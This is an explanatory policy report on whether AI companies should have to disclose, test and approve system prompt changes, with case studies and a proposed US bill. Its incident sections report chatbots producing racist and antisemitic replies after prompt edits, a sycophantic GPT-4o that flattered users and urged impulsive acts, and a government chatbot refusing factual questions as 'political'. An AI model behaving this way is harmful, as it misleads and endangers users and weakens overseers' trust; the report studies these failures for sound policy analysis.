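# Should AI Companies Have to Disclose and Test System Prompt Changes Before Release?

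## What a system prompt is and what counts as changing it

A system prompt is the standing instructions that a company or developer gives a language model before the user's messages. ChatGPT, Claude and Grok all have one. It typically sets the assistant's tone, the subjects it should avoid and the tools it may use, and it supplies facts the model could not have learned in training, such as which products the company now sells. Because the prompt is ordinary text, a company can rewrite it within minutes, and new conversations then use the new version. In July 2025 Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, produced racist abuse after changes to its prompt (Neumann, Pi and Singh, *Who Controls the Conversation?*, 2026). Cases like this motivated the proposal to legally require AI companies to disclose, test and approve such changes before release.

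Take an invented rail company, Northline, which runs a help chat on a model it rents from an AI company. Its system prompt might read:

> You are Northline's travel assistant. Answer questions about timetables, tickets and refunds. Do not discuss other train companies. If a passenger reports an injury, give the emergency number first.

A passenger types that the train came two hours late and asks for a refund. The screen shows only this question and the reply, but Northline's software also sends the model Northline's system prompt. OpenAI's Model Spec (2025), or model specification, states how the company intends its models to behave. It describes a model's input as a list of messages, each labeled with its source. Northline's prompt comes first in the list, followed by the passenger's question. The software splits the whole list into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the model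 generates a reply to all of it.

The model keeps nothing between requests. When the passenger asks a follow-up question, the software resends the prompt, the first question and the first answer along with the new question. Companies often store a processed copy of the repeated part to save money, but this doesn't change the content. Because the prompt is sent with every request, a company can edit it without changing the model. Suppose somebody at Northline adds the sentence "Offer a travel voucher before mentioning refunds." The next passenger with a late train asks the same question and gets a different answer, with nothing on the screen to explain why.

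Real prompts are longer and mostly dull. Lawfare, a site on law and security policy, quotes a line from Claude Opus 4.5's prompt that requires the model to leave out bullet points and bold type if a user asks. A product may also have several prompts. According to *System prompts*, a documentation page by Claude's maker, Anthropic, the company publishes one version of the core prompt for its current models and uses it in some chats with web search turned off. Other chats use unpublished versions.

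### Who writes the instructions, and who can read them

Northline uses another company's model through an API, which lets a developer's software send requests to the AI company's computers. At least three parties can therefore give the model instructions: the model company, the developer and the user. Their instructions can conflict, so OpenAI ranks them. It reserves the top level, "root", for rules in the Model Spec, which no message can override.

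| Layer | Who writes it | Who can override it | Who can normally read it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Root rules | OpenAI, in the Model Spec | Nobody within a conversation | Anyone, though the public text may omit some detail |
| System messages | OpenAI | OpenAI only | OpenAI; developers and users may not know they exist |
| Developer messages | The business that builds the application | OpenAI | The developer; users usually cannot |
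| User messages | The person in the chat | OpenAI and the developer | The user, and the application that passes them on |

OpenAI places guidelines below all four, as defaults that a hint can override. A request to talk like a pirate is enough to lift the guideline against swearing. OpenAI revised the Spec in October 2026, but Mowshowitz (2026) compared the two versions in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* and found the ranking fundamentally unchanged. Anthropic distinguishes a similar set of parties under other names. In *Claude's Constitution*, Askell and Carlsmith describe these parties as Anthropic, "operators" who build on its API, and users.

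OpenAI reserves the word "system" for its own messages, but most people would call Northline's text a system prompt too. The wider usage is better for a debate about law because a passenger, and perhaps Northline itself, cannot tell which company's instruction produced an answer. In *Prompt Governance?*, Neumann, Sargeant and Singh (2026) call the arrangement a "prompt stack" and point out that a reply can reflect instructions from several parties who cannot fully see one another's constraints. If Northline's assistant suddenly refuses to discuss injuries, the cause might be an edit at Northline, a system message from the model company, or something in the model's training.

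"Override" needs a qualification, because OpenAI trains its models to follow the ranking and that training sometimes fails. On its alignment blog, OpenAI reports overall rates of compliance with the Model Spec of 72% for GPT-4o, 89% for GPT-5 Thinking and 87% for the later GPT-5.4 Thinking. These figures cover the whole document, not only the ranking, so they do not measure how often a user can talk a model out of its system prompt. They do show that models do not always follow written instructions.

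### Editing a prompt and retraining a model

Training sets a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it turns input into output. A snapshot is an identifiable version of a model that does not change after release. Retraining produces a new snapshot, while editing the system prompt keeps the same one.

Companies sometimes use both methods on the same fault. Claude Opus 4.7, which Anthropic released in April 2026, tended to be wordy. *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes how Anthropic tried to fix this through training, prompting and product design. A short addition to the system prompt of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, limited the text between tool calls to 25 words and most final answers to 100. Anthropic released the addition on 16 April and removed it four days later, after finding that it made the model's coding worse. One evaluation showed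 a 3% drop for both Opus 4.7 and its predecessor.

Rollback, which means restoring the previous version after a change causes trouble, is quick with either method. OpenAI rolled back a whole snapshot in June 2025. According to its *Model Release Notes*, it withdrew a version of its o4-mini model less than a week after deployment because automated monitoring had detected a rise in flagged content.

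Changing a system prompt can take less time and fewer people than changing OpenAI's Model Spec. OpenAI says in *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) that it usually writes the Spec for a point up to three months ahead, and that training may lag behind the text. Dozens of people have contributed wording, and a broad group of staff from different departments approves the final updates. One employee with access can edit a system prompt in a few minutes, though a careful company may take much longer. Anthropic tested its limit on wordiness for several weeks, saw no decline in the evaluations it ran, and released the change with a fault that those evaluations had missed.

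Retraining also uses chips, data and specialists' time. A prompt edit takes almost no resources to make, though a longer prompt adds a little computing to every request. An edit to a popular chatbot's prompt can still affect all its users at once, but only in that product. For example, Anthropic's updates to the prompts of its web and mobile apps do not apply to developers who use the API. A company often deploys a new model snapshot both in its own apps and in other firms' products.

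System prompts are easy to edit, so companies tend to edit them often. The public record of Grok's prompt shows that xAI added or deleted instructions on 9, 12 and 15 July 2025. Edits can also be substantial. Neumann and colleagues note that, within months, Claude's published prompts went from allowing creative writing on sexual or violent themes under certain conditions to prohibiting graphic sexual or violent writing. A company could once have made such a change only by training the model or building a filter.

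It is harder to say how deeply an edit changes a model's behavior. Neumann and colleagues reviewed 287 papers and found contradictory claims about what system-level instructions can achieve. Some researchers report fewer unsafe outputs when a prompt spells out values, while others report models that stay unsafe despite explicit directives. The effect of a given wording also depends partly on how the company trained the model.

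### Changes outside the prompt

Users interact with the served system, which is the model together with its prompts, filters, tools and settings. A configuration change is any change to a deployed AI product that leaves the model's weights the same. Prompt edits are the best-known kind, but a company can alter behaviour in several other ways without changing the model name that users see.

Filters are separate programs that check what goes into or comes out of a model and block some of it. If a company lowers the threshold at which a filter blocks content, users get more refusals even though the model hasn't changed. Tools let the model do things beyond writing text, such as searching the web or making an image, so adding or removing one changes what the product can do. Changing the system prompt can also affect when the model uses a tool. In May 2025, OpenAI rewrote GPT-4o's system instructions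 so that a request for a picture would more reliably trigger the image tool, according to an earlier entry in its *Model Release Notes*.

In retrieval, software fetches web pages, files or stored memories and places them in the model's input. Any change to what goes into that input can change the answer. On 26 March 2026, Anthropic changed how Claude Code handled sessions that had been idle for over an hour. It wanted to clear the model's old reasoning from the input once, to save users time and money. A bug cleared it again on every later turn, and users complained that the assistant was forgetful and repetitive. Anthropic fixed the bug on 10 April. Neither the models nor the wording of any prompt had changed.

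Routing determines which model answers. In 2025 OpenAI began sending parts of ChatGPT conversations that showed signs of acute distress to its slower reasoning models. That October it began sending them to an updated GPT-5 Instant instead when users had selected automatic switching or a non-reasoning model. Routing can also save capacity. Since March 2026, paying users who use up their allowance of GPT-5.4 Thinking have received answers from the smaller GPT-5.4 mini.

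Default settings matter because few people change them. On 4 March 2026 Anthropic lowered Claude Code's default reasoning effort from high to medium because long pauses had made the program look frozen. It announced the change inside the product and made the setting easier to find, but most users still stayed on medium. Many complained that the assistant had become less intelligent, and Anthropic reversed the decision on 7 April.

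Because Anthropic announced that change, it was not a silent update, meaning one that materially affects behaviour but that the company does not publicly disclose. In January 2026, OpenAI reduced the time GPT-5.2 Thinking spent on a problem at two of its settings, and in doing so unintentionally reduced it at a third, called Extended, which it restored on 4 February. A duty to disclose changes in advance could not have caught the Extended cut, because OpenAI did not intend to make it, but testing or monitoring might have.

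A model's name is a poor guide to what has changed. OpenAI adjusted the conversational tone of GPT-5.2 Instant twice in under three weeks. Its note of 22 January 2026 is labelled a system prompt update. Its note of 10 February describes an update to the model in ChatGPT and the API but does not specify whether the weights changed. To users, both were the same kind of change. A legal duty that covered only prompts would apply to the January change but might miss the February one, and a company could try to avoid the duty by using training to get the tone it wanted.

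### The parts of the proposed duty

"Disclose, test and approve" bundles several obligations, and they have different costs.

Disclosure can vary in what a company reveals, to whom, and when. A company might publish the full text of a new prompt or only a notice that something has changed, or it might show the text in confidence to a regulator or outside auditor. It could do any of these before release, or within some days afterwards so that urgent fixes aren't delayed. OpenAI already commits to further transparency when it significantly adapts its models' behaviour in its own consumer products, for instance through system messages. The commitment has no deadline, and OpenAI decides which changes are significant.

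Testing can happen before release, during it, or both. A regression test, repeated after each change, checks whether something that worked before still works. Northline might keep two hundred questions about refunds and injuries and run them all after every edit. In a staged rollout, a company releases a change to a small share of users first and widens the release only if monitoring shows no harm. After the trouble with Claude Code, Anthropic promised to run a broad set of evaluations for every change to that product's system prompt, and to gradually roll out any change that might make the model less intelligent.

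Sign-off is recorded approval of a change by someone other than its author. A change log is a dated record of what changed, who changed it, why, and who approved it. Both take little effort compared with testing, and neither requires a company to disclose anything to the public.

A person can consistently support some of these measures and reject others. An engineer who fears that published prompts help attackers could favour a confidential log that investigators may open after an accident. Someone who doubts that any test can predict a chatbot's behaviour might care only about sign-off, so that no one can change a product alone. A transparency campaigner may want every prompt published and have no view on testing.

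Whoever drafts a duty must also decide whose prompts it covers. OpenAI and Anthropic write system prompts, but so do firms like Northline and private individuals who build a custom version of ChatGPT by typing instructions into a form. The duty would also go beyond large AI companies' existing safety frameworks, which are published policies on how they assess and limit severe risks from their models. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, for example, concentrates on the dangers of frontier capabilities, and such a policy might not cover an edit that made a chatbot flatter its users or lean towards a political party.

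The debate has three main positions. Supporters of a binding duty want the law to require disclosure, testing and sign-off before a changed prompt reaches users. Supporters of self-regulation would let companies decide how to check and announce their own edits, since they know the products and sometimes have to repair them within hours. Others would regulate the behaviour of the whole served system, whichever part a company has changed. They can cite Neumann and colleagues, who warn that policymakers can regulate a prompt's text without securing the behaviour its writers wanted.

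## What happened after known prompt changes

Six publicised incidents between February 2025 and September 2026 are relevant to the choice between these positions. Three involve Grok, and the others involve ChatGPT, Claude Code and a US government chatbot. OpenAI's trouble with ChatGPT began with a retrained model rather than a prompt change, and the US government did not explain why its chatbot's answers changed. Most of the detail on the other five incidents comes from the companies themselves, which chose how much to disclose.

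### Grok, February 2025

In February 2025, days after xAI released Grok 3, users of Elon Musk's social network X noticed a new instruction in the chatbot's system prompt to "ignore all sources that mention Elon Musk/Donald Trump spread misinformation" (Fortune, 2025). Grok had been naming Musk as the biggest spreader of misinformation on X, and the instruction steered it away from search results that supported this answer.

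Igor Babuschkin, a co-founder of xAI, said that an employee had made the change "without asking anyone at the company for confirmation" and that Musk had played no part. The Decoder's *xAI alters Grok chatbot to shield Elon Musk from misinformation claims* (2025) gives a slightly different account, in which a review before a larger update missed the line. So either the edit didn't need approval or a reviewer failed to spot it, and neither account mentions a test.

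Users caught the change because they could read the prompt. xAI removed the line after they reported it, apparently by 23 February, so it was probably live for a few days at most. Babuschkin defended the existing arrangement, saying that "the system is working as it should" because xAI had left its prompts open to inspection. The Decoder pointed out that the prompt told Grok never to display it. Babuschkin replied that this was only meant to stop Grok from quoting the prompt by accident.

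Open prompts were less help in explaining the next change in Grok's answers. In April The Decoder again asked who spread the most misinformation on X, and both Grok 2 and Grok 3 called the question inconclusive. According to xAI, the prompt had not changed. The Decoder suspected that the company had used some other control, such as further training, though its only evidence was the answers. When someone called for openness about those other controls too, Babuschkin answered "Good point".

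### Grok, 14 May 2025

At about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May 2025, somebody changed the prompt of the Grok account that replies to posts on X. In a statement that VentureBeat reprinted, xAI said the edit had directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic, but it did not publish the wording. Engadget reported in *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* that after the change, people who asked how often HBO had renamed its streaming service, or what a baseball player earned, got replies about "white genocide" in South Africa. Journalists, courts and human rights groups have widely disputed the claim that white farmers there face genocide.

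Nobody had approved the edit. xAI had a review process for prompt changes by then, and the company said that whoever made the edit had circumvented it. xAI didn't name the person, and heise online's *Manipulation of the system prompt* observed that it also didn't explain how one person could get such access to the prompt unnoticed. xAI didn't mention any tests, and an edit that skipped review presumably skipped testing too.

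The replies were public, so people noticed the pattern quickly. The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025) reports that New York Times reporter Aric Toler documented it the same day and that CNBC and Gizmodo confirmed it. The episode lasted "several hours on Wednesday", according to Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI*. X seems to have deleted many of the replies afterwards, which makes it harder for outsiders to reconstruct what happened.

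Grok's inconsistent answers about its instructions were no substitute for a record of the edit. It told some users that it had been instructed to treat the genocide as real, but told CNBC that nobody had programmed it to promote the idea. On 15 May it also cast doubt on the figure of six million Jews killed in the Holocaust. The Decoder suggested that the edit might have made Grok question mainstream accounts in general, but it based this on a prompt that Grok itself had recited, and xAI did not say whether the edit and the Holocaust answers were connected. By 21 May Grok was using mainstream academic sources to answer questions on both subjects.

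On 16 May xAI promised to publish Grok's prompts on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, so that the public could comment on every change. It also promised extra checks to stop employees from editing the prompt without review, and a round-the-clock team to respond to bad answers that automated systems missed. Only the extra checks addressed the cause, because publication and monitoring could at best shorten the next incident.

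### Grok, 7–8 July 2025

Grok's instructions changed again eight weeks later. At about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July, xAI updated code that fed into the Grok account on X, and the update restored a set of discarded instructions. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) reprints the company's explanation. The next day Grok posted antisemitic replies, praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler".

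xAI traced this to three of the revived instructions. One described Grok as "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct", a line that the software developer Simon Willison could not find in the prompt history xAI had published. Another told it to reflect the tone and context of the post it was answering. The last asked it to reply like a human and keep things engaging. In a thread that already contained hate speech, matching the tone meant adding more of it. Musk's first explanation, on 9 July, was that Grok had been too compliant with users who set out to manipulate it. That fits some of the replies, but Grok produced others without any such prompting.

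xAI did not say who had approved the code update or whether a reviewer could have seen that it would alter the prompt, and it mentioned no tests before release. A reviewer might have found nothing wrong with the code, because nobody had written a new instruction. To see the problem, the reviewer would have needed to compare the full text that reached the model before and after the update. The checks xAI had promised in May concerned employees who edit the prompt, and by xAI's account no employee had set out to do that here.

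xAI said its staff noticed the bad replies on the morning of 8 July and began to investigate. The update was live for 16 hours before xAI disabled the account, which puts the shutdown at about three in the afternoon. Grok therefore went on posting for roughly three hours or more after the company knew something was wrong, in spite of the monitoring team promised in May. To find the cause, xAI used ablation, in which engineers remove parts of a prompt and watch how the model's behaviour changes. It then deleted the old code, restructured the system and published the new prompt on GitHub.

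### GPT-4o, April 2025

xAI's accounts of its failures mention no testing before release. OpenAI tested GPT-4o in several ways in April 2025, and the update still went wrong. What had changed here was the model's weights. On 24 and 25 April OpenAI released a retrained GPT-4o in ChatGPT, and the new version was sycophantic, meaning that it tried too hard to please. Besides flattering people, it validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive acts, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week.

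During training, OpenAI scores a model's responses on many signals, such as correctness and safety, and adjusts the weights so that high-scoring responses become more likely. The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. Users tend to reward agreement. OpenAI's early assessment was that this signal and several other changes had together weakened the main signal that limited sycophancy, although each change had looked beneficial on its own.

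Before release, OpenAI ran automated evaluations, safety evaluations and a trial with a small number of users, and experienced staff talked to the model. The automated results were generally good and the trial users seemed to like the new version, but some of the staff testers said its behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI's release process had no evaluation for sycophancy, so the company had to weigh the testers' impressions against the favourable results. It released the new version on the basis of those results, and later said this was the wrong decision.

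OpenAI's first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributed the sycophancy to too much focus on short-term feedback and did not mention the testers' doubts. OpenAI disclosed those doubts in a longer account on 2 May. Without it, outsiders might have concluded that nobody at the company had seen any sign of trouble.

By Sunday 27 April, after two days of monitoring user feedback and internal signals, OpenAI had decided that the model was not behaving as intended. Late that night it edited the system prompt as a stopgap to reduce the harm quickly. On Monday it began restoring the previous model, which took about 24 hours to do while keeping the service stable. OpenAI did not report testing the prompt edit or measuring how well it worked. xAI had used a similar stopgap in February, after Grok 3 named Trump when asked who deserved the death penalty. It added a line to the prompt that stopped Grok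 from commenting on such cases while engineers looked for the cause.

OpenAI said it would treat problems of personality, reliability and deception as reasons to block a launch, even when the evidence was a tester's judgement and the user trial looked good. It also promised to add sycophancy evaluations, give more weight to hands-on testing and sometimes let volunteers try a version early. The company had not announced the April update in advance because it expected the effects to be subtle, and it admitted that it had put too little information in its release notes. It promised to announce even subtle updates to ChatGPT's models from then on, along with their known limitations.

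### Claude Code, April 2026

Anthropic's attempt to make Claude Code less wordy is the clearest example of a prompt edit that passed its tests and still did damage. One instruction was to "keep text between tool calls to ≤25 words" (a tool call is when the assistant runs a command or opens a file). The other was "Keep final responses to ≤100 words unless the task requires more detail."

The edit had shown no regression in several weeks of testing, and Anthropic did not say who approved it. The new lines went live on 16 April, the same day as Opus 4.7. Anyone who switched to the new model that day also got the new prompt and could not easily separate the effects of the two.

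Users had been complaining about Claude Code since early March, and at first Anthropic could not reproduce the problems. Its engineers then tested the effect of removing individual lines from the system prompt, using a broader set of evaluations than before. These tests revealed the 3% drop, and Anthropic removed the length limits after four days. A loss of that size is hard for any one user to notice. The company also said that the limits had done harm in combination with other prompt changes, so a test of the new lines alone might have missed the harm even with better evaluations.

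The same report covers two other changes that did not involve the prompt's wording: the lower default for reasoning effort, and the bug that kept clearing the model's earlier reasoning in idle sessions. Anthropic had fixed both by 10 April, six days before the length limits appeared, so the prompt edit did not overlap with either, although InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) describes all three as overlapping. The prompt edit can account for only the last four days of the six weeks of complaints.

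The other two also went wrong for different reasons. Anthropic lowered the default effort after tests showed slightly lower intelligence and much shorter waits, but later decided this was the wrong tradeoff. The bug passed human and automated code reviews and several kinds of automated tests. Engineers needed more than a week to find it, partly because two unrelated experiments made it hard to reproduce.

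Anthropic promised tighter controls on prompt edits in particular. Besides the broad evaluations and staged rollouts, it announced these measures:

- It will run the evaluations on each model separately, and it will continue to test what individual lines do.
- It has built tools that make prompt changes easier to review and audit.
- Its guidance to developers now requires that a change meant for one model apply only to that model. The length limits had been a response to Opus 4.7's wordiness, but they also affected Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6.
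- Any change that might cost intelligence will get a soak period, during which it runs under observation before going further.

More of the company's staff will also use the exact public version of Claude Code. Many had been using versions for testing new features.

A commenter on the programmers' forum Hacker News made a simpler request, that Anthropic "at least tell users when the system prompt has changed." Anthropic's list does not include that commitment. The company opened an account on X to explain its product decisions, but it can choose which ones to explain. InfoQ also reports as confirmed a Reddit user's claim that the instructions on wordiness stayed in the prompt after the reversal. But the user quoted phrases such as "short and concise", not the 25-word and 100-word limits, so Anthropic may well have removed the limits and left other requests for brevity in place.

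### America.gov, September 2026

On 29 September 2026 the Trump administration launched America.gov, a chatbot that answers questions from about 29,000 government websites. The White House's National Design Studio built it and the General Services Administration, a federal agency, runs it, according to *America.gov AI chatbot contradicted Trump, then dodged politics* (Stan, 2026). It uses Google's Gemini and xAI's Grok models.

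Reporters immediately asked the chatbot about the president's disputed claims. It told the Associated Press that official federal sources did not show that fraud had changed the result of the 2020 election. *Trump's new AI website America.gov said Biden won 2020* (Weissert, 2026) reported that the chatbot's answers began to change while Trump was still speaking at the launch event. When asked about the election again, it said it couldn't answer "political questions", and it gave the same response to questions about Trump's impeachment and felony convictions.

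The next day's answers were inconsistent. At about 9:15 a.m. the chatbot refused to tell a reporter at Axios who had won in 2020, but it told a colleague in Arkansas that Biden had won. The original answers had returned by the time the reporter's article appeared later that day (Lotz, 2026, *Ask Trump's AI chatbot who won in 2020*). News reports also differed on which subjects were affected. Raw Story's *Trump chatbot reprogrammed to stop contradicting his lies* (2026) relays that Daniel Dale, a CNN fact-checker, could no longer get an answer on whether Trump had inherited the worst inflation in history. The chatbot answered a similar question the same day, saying that official data did not support the claim, according to AFP's report in The Straits Times, *US government’s new AI chatbot pulls back from debunking Trump* (2026).

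Several causes could produce this pattern. Someone may have edited the prompt or tightened a filter, or Gemini and Grok may treat the same question differently. David Nesting, a former deputy chief information officer at the federal Office of Personnel Management, told Lotz that when a factual question is close to what a model considers too political, whether the model treats it as too political can be random. The site also stores some answers for up to two hours, so one user might see an old answer after another has received a new one.

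Stored answers cannot explain where the refusals first came from, though. Chance also seems unlikely, because several newsrooms got refusals within a day of the embarrassing answers. An edit to the prompt or a filter seems more likely, at least for the first wave, but the evidence is a small number of reporters' questions, and nobody in government had confirmed it. Some headlines went beyond this evidence. The headline on Weissert's report was that the White House made the chatbot stop answering, which the report does not establish. Dale wrote only that the administration "appears to have changed" it.

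It is still unknown who approved any change or what tests came before it. The General Services Administration did not immediately respond when Axios asked about the chatbot's guardrails. The White House said that the site "will continue to be updated" to give accurate information, but the reports mention no promise to announce those updates. From early 2027, people are due to use the site to apply for programmes such as Medicare, the public health insurance programme for older Americans, so an unexplained change could then affect those applications as well as answers about politics.

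### Sorting the cases

The table groups these changes by what seems to have gone wrong and lists the three in Anthropic's report separately. Two placements are uncertain. Grok's July failure is listed under missing review because nobody seems to have checked the instructions that the code update brought back, but xAI did not describe what review the code received. America.gov is listed under deliberate change only on the assumption that someone made an edit.

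| What went wrong | Case | Was it a prompt change? | How long it lasted | Who or what revealed it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bypassed review | Grok, May 2025 | Yes | Several hours | Users and reporters |
| Missing review | Grok, February 2025 | Yes | Probably a few days | Users who read the prompt |
| Missing review (inferred) | Grok, July 2025 | Yes, through a code update | 16 hours | xAI staff, by its own account |
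| Tests missed the fault | GPT-4o, April 2025 | No, a model update | About five days, including rollout and rollback | User feedback and internal signals |
| Tests missed the fault | Claude Code length limits, April 2026 | Yes | Four days | Ablation, during an inquiry that complaints had started |
| Tests missed the fault | Claude Code idle-session bug, March 2026 | No | 15 days | User complaints |
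| Deliberate change | Claude Code default effort, March 2026 | No | 34 days | Anthropic announced it |
| Deliberate change (unconfirmed) | America.gov, September 2026 | Unknown | On and off for about a day | Reporters |

These cases do not show how often prompt changes fail, because the companies' accounts do not give the total number of changes. OpenAI counted five major updates to GPT-4o in about a year but gave no figure for edits to its prompt. xAI changed Grok's published prompt on three days in one week of July 2025. Most prompt edits never make the news, and if nearly all of them are harmless, these cases make editing look more dangerous than it is.

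The bias could also run in the opposite direction, because these failures were unusually easy to see. Grok posts its replies in public, where bringing up South Africa in answer to a question about baseball attracts attention. People might have taken longer to notice the same edit in a private assistant. Anthropic found its 3% drop only because complaints, many of them about other faults, had prompted it to investigate. A company that never investigated would have had nothing to report. For the same reason, Grok's three entries do not show that xAI's changes fail more often than its competitors' changes.

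## The case for a binding duty

In May 2025, while Grok's replies about South Africa were still in the news, the AI Futures Project, a group of AI forecasters, asked companies to publish their system prompts and urged governments to consider requiring it. Its essay *Make The Prompt Public* argues that editing the prompt is the easiest way for an insider to slant a chatbot's answers. If the prompt is public, other people can see the edit and object.

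Ten months later, *AI Transparency* (Burtell and Mahmood, 2026) called on Congress to make the largest developers publish the values they build into their systems. Burtell and Mahmood wrote it for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank aligned with President Trump. They worry about chatbots that lean left, while the AI Futures Project worries about a chatbot that steers users towards Elon Musk's opinions.

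The AI Futures Project, like Burtell and Mahmood, cites a failure from February 2024, when Google's Gemini image generator produced pictures of racially diverse Nazi soldiers. It attributes the failure to a line in the prompt that asked for a mix of genders and ethnicities, followed by "Do not mention or reveal these guidelines." Burtell and Mahmood argue that the public found out only because the pictures contradicted well-known history. An answer about tax or immigration can lean one way without containing such an obvious error.

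### Influence that users cannot see

The first argument for a binding duty is that a single system prompt edit can reach a great many people, hundreds of millions in ChatGPT's case. The AI Futures Project compares this with Google's influence over search results. A search engine can make an idea hard to find, but a chatbot can also talk people out of it in a conversation that seems natural. The group imagines a sad user who asks for reassurance and gets a recommendation for a branded antidepressant because an advertiser paid for it.

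The group's longer-term worry is who would control AI far more capable than people, which it expects within five to ten years of the essay. It runs war games on this question, and in some of them the outcome depends on the wording of the AI's instructions. The instructions might tell the AI always to obey the company's chief executive, or to follow only legal orders that have gone through the company's normal procedures. If the instructions are public, people can object to the first version before it matters.

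The evidence that insiders have this power is stronger than the evidence that executives deliberately use it. Burtell and Mahmood quote Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, who replied "thanks for the feature request; we'll do it" to a suggestion in April 2025 that the company bias its model towards "better policies". He may well have been joking, and Burtell and Mahmood do not show that any change followed. They also cite research in which 23 of 24 models leaned left on a set of 11 political tests. Training alone could explain that result, so publishing prompts might not reveal the cause.

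Users will struggle to notice an edit to a system prompt because most of them cannot read it. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator System Prompt Transparency* (2025), Anthropic and xAI published system prompts for their chatbots, while OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta published none for their most advanced systems. Even Anthropic's published version left out the descriptions of the model's tools.

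Hidden rules can also matter for safety. Burtell and Mahmood recount that in August 2025 a whistleblower gave Reuters an internal Meta specification of about 200 pages. It allowed chatbots to have "romantic or sensual" conversations with children, and Meta removed those passages only after journalists asked about them. The document was a specification rather than a system prompt, but parents could not read either.

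### Promises that companies can drop

xAI, OpenAI and Anthropic all promised improvements after their failures, and supporters of a duty doubt that such promises will last. On 16 September 2026 Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other groups, including Consumer Reports and Public Citizen, wrote to the leaders of the US Senate. They said that voluntary commitments "reach only as far as tech companies will allow them to". Their letter concerns catastrophic risks from advanced AI and doesn't mention prompts, but the same objection applies to a promise to publish or test them.

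xAI's promise to publish Grok's prompts may be an example. In November 2025 the Future of Life Institute reported that the company regularly released the full text. By April 2026 Willison was calling Anthropic the only major AI company that published the prompts of its chat products. Either xAI had stopped keeping its published prompts up to date, or Willison did not count them for some other reason. If it had stopped, the promise lasted less than a year.

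The AI Futures Project points out that regulators, investors and customers punish an outright lie more harshly than a failure to disclose, so a company that quietly stops publishing its prompts risks little. A legal duty would make that silence a violation. The group also thinks that a duty in a single large market could change practice everywhere, since companies would find it hard to be open in one country and secretive in the rest. It recommends such a duty particularly to governments outside the United States that have few AI companies of their own to regulate.

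### Safety tests that may describe a different product

If a company changes a chatbot's system prompt after publishing test results, those results may no longer describe what users get. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) examined whether outsiders could tell when this happens. Its scorecard covers nine companies that offer models through an API: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI, Mistral, DeepSeek, Cohere and AI21.

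The Scorecard has 29 questions, such as whether a developer can choose a model version that will not change, whether the company's change log covers safety, and whether its safety reports identify the version it tested. One rater answered them from public documents and ordinary API access, and saved a source and a quoted passage for every score. A co-author then checked that this evidence supported the scores and that the rater had treated similar cases alike. The co-author did not score the companies independently, so the study does not measure how often two raters would have agreed.

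The companies averaged 16.4 of a possible 37 points, or 44.4%. Meta scored lowest, with 8 points (21.6%), and OpenAI had the most points, with 23 (62.2%). Cohere had 22 points but the highest percentage, 62.9%, because two questions about consumer chatbots did not apply to it. Meta restricted access to its API during parts of the study, which limited what the rater could check.

These totals are a rough guide to silent updates. Up to nine of the 37 points depend on how much notice a company gives before retiring a model and how long it supports one. That matters to developers but says little about whether today's chatbot is the one the company tested. The answers to individual questions are more useful:

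| What outsiders can find | Companies |
|---|---|
| Numerical results from safety tests | 7 of 9 |
| A public record that explicitly flags safety-relevant changes | 2 of 9 |
| The exact model version that the company tested, under a name developers can request | 1 of 9 (Anthropic, in part) |
| The exact model version behind the company's own chatbot | 0 of 7 |
| A way to confirm that the tested version is the one in service | 0 of 9 |

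Published safety scores can be hard to match to the model people use. OpenAI's 40-page report on GPT-5 gives scores for variants called "gpt-5-thinking" and "gpt-5-main". Developers can request dated snapshots through the API, such as the one from 7 August 2025, but the report does not say which snapshot produced the scores. A date would help only partly, because outsiders would still have to trust OpenAI's label, with no way to check that the weights, prompt and filters behind it match the ones tested.

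Companies could provide a better link between a test and the version tested. Replicate, a firm that hosts other companies' models, identifies each version by a content hash, a code computed from its files that changes if the files change. A tester who records the hash can check later that the service still uses the same version. This method could also cover a system prompt if a company included the prompt among the files.

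The Scorecard supports only the claim that the public has to rely on companies' own statements about which product they tested. It does not show that companies fail to test, or how often they change system prompts silently, because Abraham and Bucknall did not examine the prompts' content or count silent updates. They warn that a low score reflects missing public evidence and does not indicate misconduct. OpenAI and Anthropic had both tested the changes that later caused trouble, but outsiders learned the details only afterwards.

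### What each proposal would require

The most detailed proposal is the *AI Foundation Model Transparency Act of 2026*, a bill that Don Beyer, a Democrat from Virginia, introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives on 26 March 2026 with the Republican Mike Lawler and the Democrat Sara Jacobs. It would give the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, a year to write disclosure rules for large AI models. Companies would publish some information and submit more sensitive information only to the FTC. The bill will lapse if Congress does not pass it before the current session ends in January 2027.

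A company would fall under the rules if it provided a model that met any one of these tests:

- The model performs well, or could easily be modified to perform well, at tasks that pose a significant risk to security, consumers, civil rights or public health.
- It has more than 10 million monthly users, including people who use it through other firms' products.
- Users download it more than 10 million times a month.
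- Its training took more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations.

The rules would cover training data, known risks, computing power and evaluation results on subjects such as medicine and elections. Companies would also describe how they try to align the model with a federal risk framework, a similar standard or their own model specification. They could black out passages for security or public safety if they briefly explained why. Fully open-source models would be exempt. The FTC would treat a violation as an unfair or deceptive business practice, with the usual penalties.

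The bill never mentions system prompts, but it requires "an overview of past edits to such model", and the FTC might decide that this includes edits to the prompt. A company could answer that the bill defines a foundation model as something trained on data, so changing the prompt does not edit the model. Even if the FTC included prompt edits, an overview of past edits would not tell users about a change before it reached them.

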